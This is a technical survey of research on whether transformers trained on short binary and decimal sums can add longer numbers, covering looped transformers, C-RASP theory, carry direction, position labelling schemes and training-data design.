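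A *looped transformer* applies the same block of layers repeatedly. The number of repetitions can grow with the input, so depth can vary while the number of parameters stays fixed. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop for adding binary numbers. In each round, one row holds the digits so far and another holds the carries still to add. The network adds each column without carrying to get a new row of digits. It then marks every column where both rows had a 1 and moves those marks one place left to get a new row of carries.

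Here is the loop for 0111 + 0001, or 7 + 1, which has a chain of length 2:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0111 | 0110 | 0100 | 0000 | 1000 |
| Carries to add | 0001 | 0010 | 0100 | 1000 | 0000 |

A chain of length *L* takes *L* + 2 rounds. The longest possible chain in *n* columns has length *n* − 1, so it takes *n* + 1 rounds, the number that Fan and colleagues prove is sufficient.

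The table also shows that stopping the loop too early gives a wrong answer. After two rounds the digits are 0100, so the network would output 4 for 7 + 1. After three rounds it would output 0. Stopping late does no harm in this procedure, because the digits stop changing once no carries are left.

Fan and colleagues trained looped networks without showing them these intermediate rows. They ran the block once for each digit in the input numbers and checked only the final answer, which trained the block to finish short sums in a few rounds and keep going on longer ones. The network also added the original input back in at every round, so that later rounds could still use it. It produced all the answer digits at once, in ordinary order.

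Trained on fewer than 20 binary digits, these networks remained almost perfect on sums ten digits longer than any in training. Ordinary networks failed at that length, and pause tokens did not bring them up to the same accuracy. Fan and colleagues stopped the loop either after a known number of rounds or at the round where the network was most confident in its output. Both rules worked well for addition because the answer usually settled and then stayed the same for some rounds.

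Later work found this success much less dependable. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, used the same architecture with a block of three layers. They also trained on fewer than 20 binary digits, but tested on 20 to 60 and repeated the training 32 times. Some runs stayed accurate far beyond the training lengths, while others with similar training accuracy lost accuracy sharply soon after 20 digits.

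They compared several ways of choosing the number of rounds during training. In the learned version, a small extra component estimates the probability of stopping after each round. Training samples a stopping round from these probabilities, checks the answer at that round and rewards choices that lead to low error. At test time, the network stops at the most probable round.

| Rounds during training | Correct at some round | Correct where it stops | Spread between runs |
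|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 points |
| One per digit | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 points |
| One per digit, varied by up to 5 | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 points |
| Learned | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 points |

The first two result columns are averages over test lengths from 20 to 60, and the spread is the standard deviation of the first column. A network trained with exactly 20 rounds often reached the right answer in an earlier round but ended on a wrong one. Varying the number of rounds largely fixed this, because the network learned to give the same answer across neighbouring rounds. Learned stopping also raised accuracy, but even with it, average accuracy stayed above 90 percent only up to 30 digits.

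The stopping rule can go wrong during training. Without a term encouraging varied stopping points, it settled on a small number of rounds, and the network then produced the right answer at some round for only 12.5 percent of the longer sums.

A looped block that uses one round per digit does about as much sequential work as a network that writes the answer one digit at a time. To add two 60-digit numbers, a three-layer block applies 180 layers in sequence, while a three-layer network writing the 61 answer digits, units first, applies 183. The loop writes no intermediate tokens and could stop early on sums with short carry chains, but it needs a reliable way to detect when the sum is complete. A block that used prefix doubling would need far fewer rounds, but because every round uses the same weights, it would have to keep track of how far back to look next.

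*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examines how a looped model can keep track of its progress, using a task in which the model follows a series of links between entities. The model used an internal cue to select the next link, and the cue still worked beyond the 12 links seen in training. When the researchers altered the cue at the fourteenth link of a 20-link input, accuracy at that step fell to 9.4 percent. A looped model that handles carry chains longer than those in its training presumably needs a similarly reusable signal.

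The addition failures in the study by Kuo and colleagues probably had little to do with running out of rounds. If the test numbers were random, the longest carry sequence would average at most 5.9 columns even in 60-digit sums, according to a bound proved by Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann. Limiting training to ten rounds gave slightly better accuracy than allowing 20 (48.7 percent against 45), though a limit of five reduced it to 26.3 percent. In testing, the learned rule could use up to 30 rounds, which is more than enough for most random sums. A 60-digit sum constructed to have the longest possible chain would need 61 rounds if the carry moved one column per round, so the network would have to stop before completing half of them.

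## Predicting whether the carry rule will extend to longer numbers

A transformer can have weights that carry correctly through any number of columns, but training may not find them. The training data contains numbers only up to some length, and many different rules give the right answer for all of those. For example, the direct-lookup head with a penalty of 60 resolves every chain shorter than 20 columns, so training on ten-digit sums produces no errors to correct, but the head can fail on 21-digit numbers. *Length generalization*, being correct on inputs longer than any in training, depends on which of the rules that fit the training data the network learns.

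In 2024, Zhou and colleagues proposed the *RASP-L conjecture* to predict when transformers will extend a task to longer inputs. RASP is a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer, and RASP-L restricts how its programs can use position. According to the conjecture, transformers tend to succeed when a simple RASP-L program solves the task, and otherwise tend to fail. Experiments supported the conjecture, but nobody had proved it. RASP-L also lacked a complete formal definition, so it was hard to show that no RASP-L program solves a given task. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) worked on both problems in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, using a related language called C-RASP.

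### Programs that count

A C-RASP program computes a list of values at every position of its input. Some values are true or false, and others are whole numbers. The program can check which symbol is at a position, combine conditions with "and" and "not", and count how many positions so far meet a condition. It can also add, subtract and compare counts. Its answer is the last value it computes at the last position.

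Suppose each input symbol is a column state, written G, P or K. This program decides whether more columns generate than kill:

1. generates(*i*) = the number of positions *j* ≤ *i* that hold G
2. kills(*i*) = the number of positions *j* ≤ *i* that hold K
3. answer(*i*) = generates(*i*) > kills(*i*)

For G P K G, the counts of G and K at the last position are 2 and 1, so the answer is yes. A transformer can count with an attention head that weights every position equally. If each G position holds a 1 and the others hold a 0, the average is the number of Gs divided by the number of positions. The average for K has the same denominator, so the feed-forward block can compare the two directly.

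In the fuller version of the language, a program can also use position in two restricted ways. It can test whether a position fits a repeating pattern, such as odd or even, and it can look back a fixed distance. That distance is written into the program, so it can't grow with the input.

### The idealised learner

Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised learner. To choose a transformer for inputs of up to *n* symbols, the learner gets the correct output for every input of length *n*/2 or less. It picks a transformer that reproduces all of these outputs and has almost the lowest possible complexity score. The score adds up the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the size of the weights and the strength of any attention that depends on position alone. This last term discourages heads from attending across distances that never mattered in training.

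If a C-RASP program solves the task, then beyond some training length the learner always picks a transformer that is correct up to length *n*, twice the length it trained on. The proof translates the program into a *limit transformer*, a mathematical object that represents a single algorithm for inputs of every length and uses position only in the two ways above. The algorithm's complexity score stays below a fixed bound at every input length, and only finitely many algorithms stay below that bound. Each incorrect one makes a mistake on some input, so once the training inputs are long enough to include a mistake by each of them, only correct algorithms remain.

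To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The tasks were eight algorithmic problems and 17 *regular languages*, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. A test string counted as correct only if the network got every step right. The networks succeeded on longer strings for all 13 languages that have C-RASP programs and failed for the four that the paper proves have none. The researchers chose network sizes and training settings partly by performance on strings of nearly 100 symbols, so the best evidence comes from lengths 101 to 150, which were not used in those choices.

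Circuit classes predict these results much less well. The networks generalized to longer inputs on a task made of several interleaved majority problems, which is outside AC0, but failed on a language in AC0 that is the same problem as computing the carry.

### The carry from the units upwards

This language uses the symbols *a*, *b* and *e*, and contains every string whose last symbol other than *e* is *b*. A sum can be written as such a string by reading its columns from the units upwards, with *b* for a column that generates a carry, *a* for one that kills it and *e* for one that propagates it. The last symbol other than *e* then represents the highest column that doesn't propagate, which determines the carry out of the top column. For 5555 + 4445 the string is *beee*, which is in the language, so there is a carry. For 5555 + 4444 the string is *eeee*, which isn't in the language, so there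 is no carry.

Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program recognises this language, even with the two uses of position. If one did, running it at every position would show which columns send out a carry. Adding a few lines to check one place back would then find any generate column that receives a carry. Such a column exists only if two generate columns have nothing but propagate columns between them. Andreas Krebs proved in 2008 that a counting logic at least as powerful as basic C-RASP can't detect this pattern, and Huang and colleagues extended the result to programs that use position.

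Counting the columns of each type doesn't capture their order. A generate column followed by a kill column produces the same totals as the reverse order, but the carries differ. A program can distinguish these two cases by checking what came before each column. But every further column can change the answer again, and a program of fixed size has only a fixed number of checks.

The result doesn't quite prove that the idealised learner fails on the carry. The guarantee covers every task a limit transformer can express, and the paper leaves open whether those include tasks with no C-RASP program. The evidence of failure on the carry comes from the experiment, where the same language was one of the four that the networks didn't extend to longer inputs.

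### Adding zero

Huang and colleagues prove that no limit transformer can perform the full task of adding two *n*-digit numbers. They imagine splitting the input between two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has the first half, and Bob has the second half and wants to compute everything the network computes at his positions.

In an unrestricted transformer, Bob's positions could attend to any of Alice's, so he might need her whole input. A limit transformer rounds its attention scores to a fixed number of bits, and position affects them only through nearby distances and repeating patterns. Alice's positions therefore fall into a fixed number of groups, and each of Bob's positions gives the same attention score to every position in a group. For each group in each layer, Alice only has to send the number of positions and the sum of their value vectors. The whole message takes at most *C* log *N*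 bits for an input half of length *N*, where *C* depends on the network but not on *N*.

If Alice's half is a number and Bob's half is zero, the answer is Alice's number, so her message has to identify every digit of it. That takes *N* bits for a binary number with *N* digits. If *C* is 100, her message has about 997 bits for a 1,000-digit number, which is slightly too few. For a million-digit number, it has about 1,993 of the million bits needed.

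Adding zero involves no carries, but the limit transformer still fails at it because it cannot copy digits from the right places in a long input. Pairing the digits of two numbers also requires this copying.

The same argument, in a derivation original to this report, rules out computing just the leading digit. For any two different first numbers, some second number produces a leading 1 when added to the larger but not when added to the smaller. For 5554 and 5555, that second number is 4445, since 5554 + 4445 = 9999 and 5555 + 4445 = 10000. Alice must therefore send a different message for each of the 10ⁿ possible first numbers, and her message is too short for that.

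The theorem implies that if the learner keeps fitting longer and longer sums, some part of its complexity score must keep growing. This is consistent with the adders of Feng and colleagues, whose width or internal numbers grow with the length of the input.

### The carry from the top down

If the network has already paired the digits, so that each position holds a column state, the direction of reading makes a large difference. The following argument is this report's own inference from the C-RASP results.

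From the top digit down, the column that determines the final carry is the first one that doesn't propagate. Nothing after it matters. A C-RASP program can find it without using position:

1. deciders(*i*) = the number of positions *j* ≤ *i* that hold G or K
2. hit(*i*) = position *i* holds G, and deciders(*i*) = 1
3. hits(*i*) = the number of positions *j* ≤ *i* where hit(*j*) is true
4. carry(*i*) = hits(*i*) ≥ 1

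Here it is for 5555 + 4445 = 10000 and for 5255 + 4445 = 9700:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5555 + 4445:** column state | P | P | P | G |
| Deciders so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hit | no | no | no | yes |
| Carry | no | no | no | yes |
| **5255 + 4445:** column state | P | K | P | G |
| Deciders so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hit | no | no | no | no |
| Carry | no | no | no | no |

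In the second sum, the units column generates a carry, but the hundreds column has already settled the question.

The program also indicates how many layers the network needs. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) prove that C-RASP without positions is equivalent to transformers that round their numbers to fixed precision everywhere except in the sums inside attention. Each level of nested counting corresponds to one layer. Line 3 counts positions that line 1 helps to select, so the program has two levels, and two layers are enough once the column states are available.

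They tested this correspondence on strings of alternating blocks of *a*s and *b*s. By their theorem, one layer can recognise strings with three blocks but not four, two layers can recognise four but not five, and so on. Trained one-layer networks scored 100 percent on three blocks and 22 percent on four. Two-layer networks scored 100 percent on four and 51 percent on five. The match became looser with more blocks. Ten layers should be enough for twelve blocks, but the trained networks reached only 62 percent.

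A model that reads ordinary notation sees the second number from its highest digit down, which is the favourable direction for deciding the first digit of the answer. Putting the units digit first makes prefix doubling possible under a causal mask, but it turns the same decision into recognizing the language that C-RASP can't express. C-RASP could even express the pairing of digits if the prompt were interleaved, giving both thousands digits, then both hundreds digits and so on. The two digits of each column would always be adjacent, and testing whether a position is odd or even would show where each column starts.

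### Carries into inner columns

The program computes only the carry out of the top column. Each later digit of the answer depends on the carry into its own column, and to find that carry, the network has to start reading in the middle of the number.

In 42761583 + 53238464 = 96000047, the column states from left to right are P K P P P P G K. The second digit of the sum is 6 because a carry from the G crosses four propagate columns. A program that scans from the leftmost column reaches the K before the G and outputs no carry. To produce the 6, the network has to start one column to the right of the K, so the position that writes the 6 must locate its own column in the prompt.

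A network can't find the digit it needs in the second number by looking back a fixed distance, because that distance grows with the length of the numbers. If the answer has room for one extra digit, the column's digit in the second number is always *n* + 1 tokens before the last token written, which is 5 tokens for four-digit numbers and 9 for eight-digit numbers. Twenty-digit numbers require looking back 21 tokens, and a network trained only on the shorter lengths has seen no examples that require this.

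Counting doesn't solve the problem either. A C-RASP program can count the digits it has written and, at each prompt position, the columns up to that point. The network needs the prompt position where these two counts match. But C-RASP can't test whether an earlier position's count equals the current position's count, because the condition it applies to each earlier position can depend only on that position and what precedes it.

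The digits already written determine the carry inside a chain, and if the units digit is written first, they determine every carry. In both cases, the network must still find the right columns. Special position encodings can supply the missing match between columns, but these theorems do not cover that setting.

### Flip-flops in practice

The flip-flop experiments by Liu and colleagues show how trained transformers handle the carry's memory problem without having to pair digits. Each sequence had 512 tokens, in pairs of an instruction and a bit. In training, 80 percent of the instructions were to ignore the bit, 10 percent to write it to memory and 10 percent to read the memory. The researchers then tested the networks on much rarer kinds of sequence, in which either 98 percent or 10 percent of the instructions were to ignore the bit.

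By our calculation, a read has to look back about 10 instructions on average in the training data, about 64 in the sparse test and about 2 in the dense test. Sequence length stayed the same, so these tests covered unusual sequences, much like testing an adder on longer carry chains in numbers of a familiar length.

A one-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that updates an internal memory one token at a time, made no errors in any of 100 training runs, with a twentieth of the training examples. The transformers looked perfect on new sequences like those in training but made scattered errors on both unusual kinds. Their error rate varied widely between training runs and even within the same run.

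The transformers got most sparse reads right and still failed on some dense ones, so they had not simply learned to look only at recent tokens. If they had, they would have done little better than guessing on most of the sparse sequences and had no trouble with the dense ones. Liu and colleagues think several causes are at work, including the diluted softmax attention and misdirected hard attention covered by their proofs.

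The researchers trained 10,625 transformers to find a way to reduce these errors. Rewarding sharper attention reduced them by about a factor of ten, but some of the sharpened heads then attended to an old write near the start of the sequence. Larger networks and more data of the same kind helped less. Training on the rare sequences themselves worked best by far, though only 6 of those 25 runs had no detected errors. Anyone training an adder should therefore expect runs with equally good training scores to differ in accuracy on long carry chains.

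### An algorithm for finite-state rules

Previously, using C-RASP as a predictor required someone to find a program or prove that none existed. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, August 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program that doesn't use position. Its running time is polynomial in the number of different effects that a string can have on the machine. For the carry, there are only three such effects, the column states.

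The algorithm tries to rebuild the machine from counters. It looks for a counter that captures some of the machine's behaviour, factors it out and repeats this on what is left. The language has a program if the algorithm can continue until nothing is left, and otherwise it has none.

The paper also gives a quicker test that every qualifying language must pass. Call an effect *stable* if applying it twice is the same as applying it once. A language fails if its machine has two different stable effects and reading more symbols can turn each into the other. Generate and kill are both stable. When the machine reads from the units upwards, a kill column after a generate column changes the overall effect to kill, and a later generate column changes it back, so the carry fails. When it reads from the top down, no later column can change generate or kill, so the carry passes. Passing isn't always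 enough, but the four-line program shows that the top-down carry qualifies. More generally, every R-trivial language, whose machine never returns to a state it has left, has a C-RASP program.

The algorithm's predictions held up well in experiments on 125 languages. The researchers trained networks without position encodings on strings of up to 50 symbols, to report the machine's state after each symbol. Accuracy stayed close to perfect at up to 500 symbols on languages with a program, but collapsed soon after 50 on the others. For 100 of the languages, the researchers also tried ten times as much training data, which made no real difference.

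Yang and colleagues obtained these scores under favourable conditions. For each language, they chose the network settings that did best on the longest test strings, and they tried up to 1,000 random starting points to find five runs that were perfect at the training lengths. The successes show what training can achieve, but an ordinary run may do worse. The failures are more convincing because they occurred even in the best of these runs.

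Earlier work by Li and Cotterell suggested that transformers generalize to longer inputs only on R-trivial languages. Yang and colleagues point out that this work tested just three of the other languages that have C-RASP programs. The disagreement doesn't affect the carry rule, because on both accounts it should extend to longer numbers when the digits run from the most significant down, but not when they run from the units up.

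### How long the training numbers must be

The guarantee of Huang and colleagues promises success beyond some training length but doesn't say what that length is. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) gave the first figures for limit transformers in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. For one layer at finite precision, two networks that nearly agree on all inputs up to a certain length also nearly agree on all longer ones. Up to a constant factor, this length is the larger of

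2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε².

In the first term, *p* is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores. With eight bits and a gap of 1, this term is 256. Halving the gap raises it to 65,536. In the second term, *L* measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of any repeating position pattern, and |Σ| is the number of different symbols. τ is the furthest fixed distance back that a head attends, and ε is the permitted error. Doubling τ quadruples the term. The bound gives a sufficient length, but a much shorter one may be enough.

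With more layers, no general formula of this kind can exist. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs with only two levels of counting. They show that a program can encode a set of equations to be solved in whole numbers, so that it accepts a string only if its symbol counts solve them. If a sufficient training length were computable, checking every string up to that length would show whether a solution exists. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can determine this for all such equations.

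The top-down carry program has two levels of counting, but this result does not apply to it because the program only compares counts with fixed numbers and never subtracts one count from another. For programs restricted in this way, Yang and colleagues prove that a training length exponential in the size of the program is enough, and that some programs need it.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) examines the number of training examples. It begins with an apparent counterexample to the theory. No C-RASP program can tell whether the number of 1s in a string is even. If the string can contain at most *k* 1s, however, a program can check the count against a list of the even numbers up to *k*. According to the theory, transformers should then generalize to longer strings, but they fail even for *k* = 50.

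Zetzsche and colleagues attribute the failures to the list, which makes the program long. They prove that a number of examples exponential in program size is enough, which for this task means exponential in *k*. Checking whether a string has more than *k* 1s needs a program that grows only with log *k*, and trained networks extended that task to longer strings almost perfectly. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the examples needed, so it is consistent with the failures but doesn't prove that they had to happen.

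The carry has a similar bounded version, and this derivation is also original. A C-RASP program that reads from the units upwards can handle every sum with at most *k* generate and kill columns. It needs one clause for each *m* from 1 to *k*, which is true when there have been exactly *m* such columns so far and the *m*th one generates. This program also avoids subtraction, so the bound of Zetzsche and colleagues applies and grows exponentially with *k*. In random decimal sums, nine columns in ten generate or kill, so 100-digit numbers would need about 90 clauses or more. The same four-line program works at every length when the digits are read from the top down.

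### Other position encodings and real training

Huang and colleagues' theorem covers networks that learn a separate vector for each position and networks with no position encoding. Yang, Veseli and colleagues cover only networks with no position encoding. Many language models use other schemes, such as RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang extended their results on depth to RoPE and ALiBi, but only for what a network can represent. There is no matching guarantee about what it will learn.

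The idealised learner also differs greatly from real training. It sees every possible input up to its training length and, from all the transformers that fit those inputs exactly, chooses one of nearly minimal complexity. Real training uses a sample of the inputs and adjusts the weights in small steps. The learner's data includes every ten-digit sum, however long its carry chain, but a random training set of a million such sums would probably have no chain longer than 7.

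## Training a model to add longer numbers

Anyone training an adder has to choose how to split numbers into tokens, how to line up the two numbers, how to encode positions and which sums to train on. The C-RASP results suggest that lining up the digits will be at least as hard as carrying, and most of the progress in experiments has come from making the digits easier to line up.

### Tokens and separators

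The size of a token determines how often a carry passes through it. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, measured this effect on a related task. A transformer read a whole number *n*, written in one of six bases, and output *n*/2 if it was even or 3*n* + 1 if it was odd. When a number is tripled in base 6, the carry out of a digit depends only on that digit. In base 8, some digits pass on whatever carry they receive, so a carry can travel through several digits. The network needed about 410 training numbers to reach 90 percent accuracy in base 6 and about 6,200 in base 8, even though numbers are longer in base 6. In base 8, accuracy on odd numbers also fell as the longest run of carry-passing digits grew.

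No base has this advantage for adding two numbers, because in every base some digit pairs sum to one less than the base and so propagate a carry. Three-digit tokens make such columns a hundred times rarer, but the network then has to learn a million pairs of tokens instead of a hundred. Gomezjurado Gonzalez's results suggest that larger bases require more training data, since base 24, where carries don't travel either, needed about 2,000 training numbers. Most of the adders below use one token per digit.

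Extra tokens between the digits can help too. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without written steps. Putting a space between digits raised the share of correct answers from 1 to 89 percent. The space just before each answer digit gives the network an additional position for computing that digit. The network learned the middle digits last because they depend on the most distant inputs. This is strong evidence that format matters, though it comes from multiplication at a single length.

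### Lining up the columns

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, studied the errors a model makes when it is trained on ten-digit sums and then given eleven-digit ones. (This is a different group from the one behind the RASP-L conjecture.) The model often added the wrong digits, using ones next to those it should have used. On longer sums, errors were about as common at positions with a carry as at those without.

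To fix this, they labeled the columns in the text. With these *index hints*, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1, so the network can match digits by their letters. They combined the hints with units-first digits and a position scheme called FIRE, which adjusts each attention score by a learned function of distance. FIRE scales the distance by the position of the attending token, so the function's input stays in the range seen in training even on longer prompts. The drawback is that the hints double the length of the text, and the model has to write the letters as well as the digits.

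Two methods from May 2024 put the same information into the position encoding instead. In *Position Coupling*, Cho and colleagues give every digit of the same place value the same position label. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, do much the same with *Abacus embeddings*, which count each digit's place from the start of its own number. For 653 + 49 = 702, the labels are:

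| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Second number | | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Answer | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Position coupling, starting at 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Abacus, starting at 1 | | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Unlike position coupling, Abacus works without the padding zeros, but it requires all the numbers to be written units first. Counting from the left in ordinary notation would give the 6 of 653 and the 4 of 49 the same label, although the 6 is in the hundreds column and the 4 is in the tens.

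Shared labels avoid the problem that ruled out looking back a fixed distance. When the network writes the hundreds digit of the answer, it is at the tens digit, which position coupling labels 7. It needs the two digits labelled 6 for the column sum and the three labelled 7 for the carry. A head can find these digits by comparing labels, which works the same way for numbers of any length.

Each label has its own learned vector, so a label that never appears in training is useless. During training, both methods therefore start the numbering at a random label. McLeish and colleagues drew the starting label from 1 to 100 and trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, so training covered labels up to about 120. As expected, their models could add numbers of up to about 120 digits. Adding longer numbers requires a wider range of starting labels and more training.

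### How far the models got

Zhou and colleagues trained six-layer networks on 30 million sums with numbers of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs got more than 98 percent of 100-digit sums right. Cho and colleagues needed only one layer. In both studies, longer training numbers extended the range:

| Longest numbers in training | Zhou and colleagues, best run | Cho and colleagues, median run |
|---|---|---|
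| 10 digits | 10 | 70 |
| 20 digits | 25 | 135 |
| 30 digits | 45 | 200 (longest tested) |
| 40 digits | 100 (longest tested) | 200 (longest tested) |

The second result column gives the greatest length at which the median of eight runs exceeded 95 percent. The same method, trained on numbers of up to 160 digits, did well on 500-digit sums. However, Cho and colleagues picked the best version of each network by its loss on 200-digit sums. The networks didn't train on such sums, but someone without long test examples could not have made the same choice.

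McLeish and colleagues trained 16-layer networks for a day on a single graphics card, using 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. When tested on longer numbers, up to 100 digits, networks with Abacus embeddings alone got 92.9 percent of answers right. Repeating a block of layers and feeding the original input back into each layer raised this to 99.1 percent. Both figures are means over three runs, and an answer counts as right only if every digit is correct.

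All three groups tested on random sums, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models handle long carry chains. By the count used earlier in this report, fewer than 1 percent of random 200-digit sums contain a chain of length 4 or more, so a model that failed on all of them could still pass the 95 percent mark. There is some reason to think the models do better than that, because they write the units digit first, and a network that follows the local rule handles every chain length alike, but random test scores can't confirm that a model follows the rule.

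### Luck in training

Zhou and colleagues found that success depended heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. They trained ten networks on identical data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. All ten were perfectly accurate at the lengths in the training data, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. McLeish and colleagues describe the results in this work as ranging from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0 percent at 90.

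Another 15 runs combined three sets of starting weights with five data orders. Changing only the data order also made a large difference, although some starting weights did well with every order. A network with 268 million parameters was no more reliable than one with 25 million, and stronger regularization (such as penalties on large weights) helped only slightly. Training loss therefore does not predict which run will work on longer numbers. Someone who needs a reliable adder has to train several networks and test each on longer numbers than it was trained on.

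Shared labels seem to reduce this variation, since Cho and colleagues report medians and McLeish and colleagues report means, while Zhou and colleagues report their best run. A model with no position labels is less likely to learn addition well. Cho and colleagues prove that a one-layer network without position information gives the same first answer token for any two prompts that contain the same tokens in a different order and end with the same token. Such a network can get at most 6.2 percent of three-digit sums and 0.13 percent of five-digit sums right.

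Deeper networks can infer positions from the causal mask, and on some tasks this works well. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, trained eight-layer networks to copy ten tokens after a gap of 15 to 25 tokens, then tested them on other gaps. Networks with no position encoding did best, ahead of ALiBi, and RoPE came last. For addition, however, Zhou and colleagues found that FIRE beat no encoding. Copying a block doesn't require pairing digits from two numbers, so the two results don't really conflict, and the addition experiments are the better guide for an adder.

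### Putting long chains into the training data

The mix of lengths in the training data should be set before the mix of carries. Nine in ten whole numbers below 10²⁰ have 20 digits, so drawing numbers uniformly would produce few shorter ones. McLeish and colleagues used every pair of lengths equally often, and the other two groups also balanced the lengths.

Balancing the lengths of the numbers still leaves long carry chains very rare. Even if all 20 million sums had 20 digits, random sampling would produce about 1,350 chains of length 5 or more, about one of length 8 or more, and most likely none of length 10. A training set meant to cover long chains therefore has to include sums constructed to contain them.

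Training sums with long carry chains are easy to construct. One column gets two digits that sum to 10 or more, the next *k* columns to the left get pairs that sum to 9, and the rest get random digits. Each such sum should have a partner in which the carry never starts, as with 5555 + 4445 and 5555 + 4444. Without these partners, every long run of columns that sum to 9 in the training set would come with a carry, and the network could learn to predict a carry from the run alone. Quirke and colleagues also enriched their training data with rare carry cases.

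*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) gives the clearest report of how carry-heavy examples affect training. Zarechnev worked with the AI model Claude to train very small one-layer networks to add ten-digit numbers for the AdderBoard. At first, carry-heavy examples made up 30 percent of the training data, and the program removed them once per-digit accuracy passed 90 percent. Accuracy then fell, the examples came back, and the cycle repeated, so training never settled. Only about one seed in ten produced a working adder.

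Zarechnev then raised the share of carry examples to 0.8 and reduced it gradually between training steps 10,000 and 80,000, on a fixed schedule that didn't depend on accuracy. All three seeds tried at that point succeeded. If the true success rate had still been one in ten, the chance of three successes in three runs would have been one in a thousand, so the improvement is almost certainly real. But three runs are too few to establish a rate of 100 percent, because a method that works 40 percent of the time would succeed in all three about once in 16 tries. Zarechnev also changed the share and the schedule together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

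### What training fails to find

The AdderBoard gives a rough comparison of what a transformer can represent and what training finds. When Papailiopoulos first gave the task to two AI coding agents, their trained networks had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. By April 2026, the smallest trained network on the list had 62 parameters, while the smallest hand-coded one had 10. Zarechnev describes a trained network with 57 parameters that was not on the list at that time.

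Zarechnev calls the difference the "discoverability gap" and puts it at 1.43 times, comparing a trained network of 57 parameters with hand-coded networks of 36 to 40. Against the ten-parameter hand-coded entry, it is 5.7 times. Both figures depend on how hard people have searched for smaller networks of either kind. The trained networks shrank a hundredfold mainly because contestants found ways to use one weight for several jobs, and the hand-coded ones have shrunk too. The gap compares sizes only for ten-digit numbers, so it doesn't measure whether training finds a rule that works at any length.

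### Failure in stages

A single accuracy score on longer numbers doesn't show why a model failed. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) separates the causes in a very small transformer. (OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) Shintani trained the network on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in ordinary digit order with padding, as in 49+07=056. The network failed on three-digit sums, even though its training sums included every combination of two digits and an incoming carry, and so covered every local rule that three-digit addition needs.

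Shintani looked for the first cause of failure, added training data aimed at it, and then looked for what remained:

| Failure | Test that identifies it | Training data that reduced it | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | the same small sums with an extra zero, such as 049+007=0056 | the small sums in both layouts | 0.08% to 44% correct |
| Hundreds digit treated as a carry marker | whether the network prefers the carry value to the true hundreds digit | examples aimed at this confusion | 0% to 3.3% correct, and the preference reverses |
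| Right upper digits, wrong lower digits | share of fully correct answers among those with the top two digits right | lower digits taught together with the right upper digits | 45% to 74% |
| Tens digit wrong | whether the tens digit is too low without a carry out of the tens, and too high with one | examples aimed at the direction of the error | 66% to 82% correct |

The rows use different test sets, so their scores don't form one sequence. The first three rows come from a one-layer network and the last from a two-layer one. The 3.3 percent figure for the second failure is for sums with no carry into the hundreds.

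The first failure is striking because the sums were familiar, yet adding one zero to each number cut accuracy from 92 percent to almost nothing. The second failure happens because the hundreds digit of the answer in two-digit addition always equals the carry out of the tens, so a network that outputs the carry there makes no mistakes in training.

For several of these steps, Shintani ran a control with the same amount of extra data but without the targeted content. In the second step, the control left accuracy close to zero, so the improvement came from the content of the examples. The last repair did better than its control in nine of ten paired runs.

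Shintani's simplified versions of position coupling and Abacus did not solve the layout problem, and accuracy on the re-padded sums was at or near 0 percent. This doesn't contradict the 2024 results, because the versions were not exact reproductions and Shintani's network trained on only one length, whereas Cho, McLeish and their colleagues trained on every length up to a maximum. The failure suggests that shared labels work only if the training data also varies the layout.

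### Is the layout at fault?

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that researchers have misdiagnosed the problem. Wei attributes long-range dependency to writing numbers in a line and processing them in a fixed number of steps, and claims that a better arrangement removes it.

Wei's example multiplies binary numbers on a grid. The cell in row *i* and column *j* starts with the product of bit *i* of one number and bit *j* of the other. At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column, where each cell keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next cell. Each cell's update depends only on its immediate neighbourhood. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits and then multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without error in the tests.

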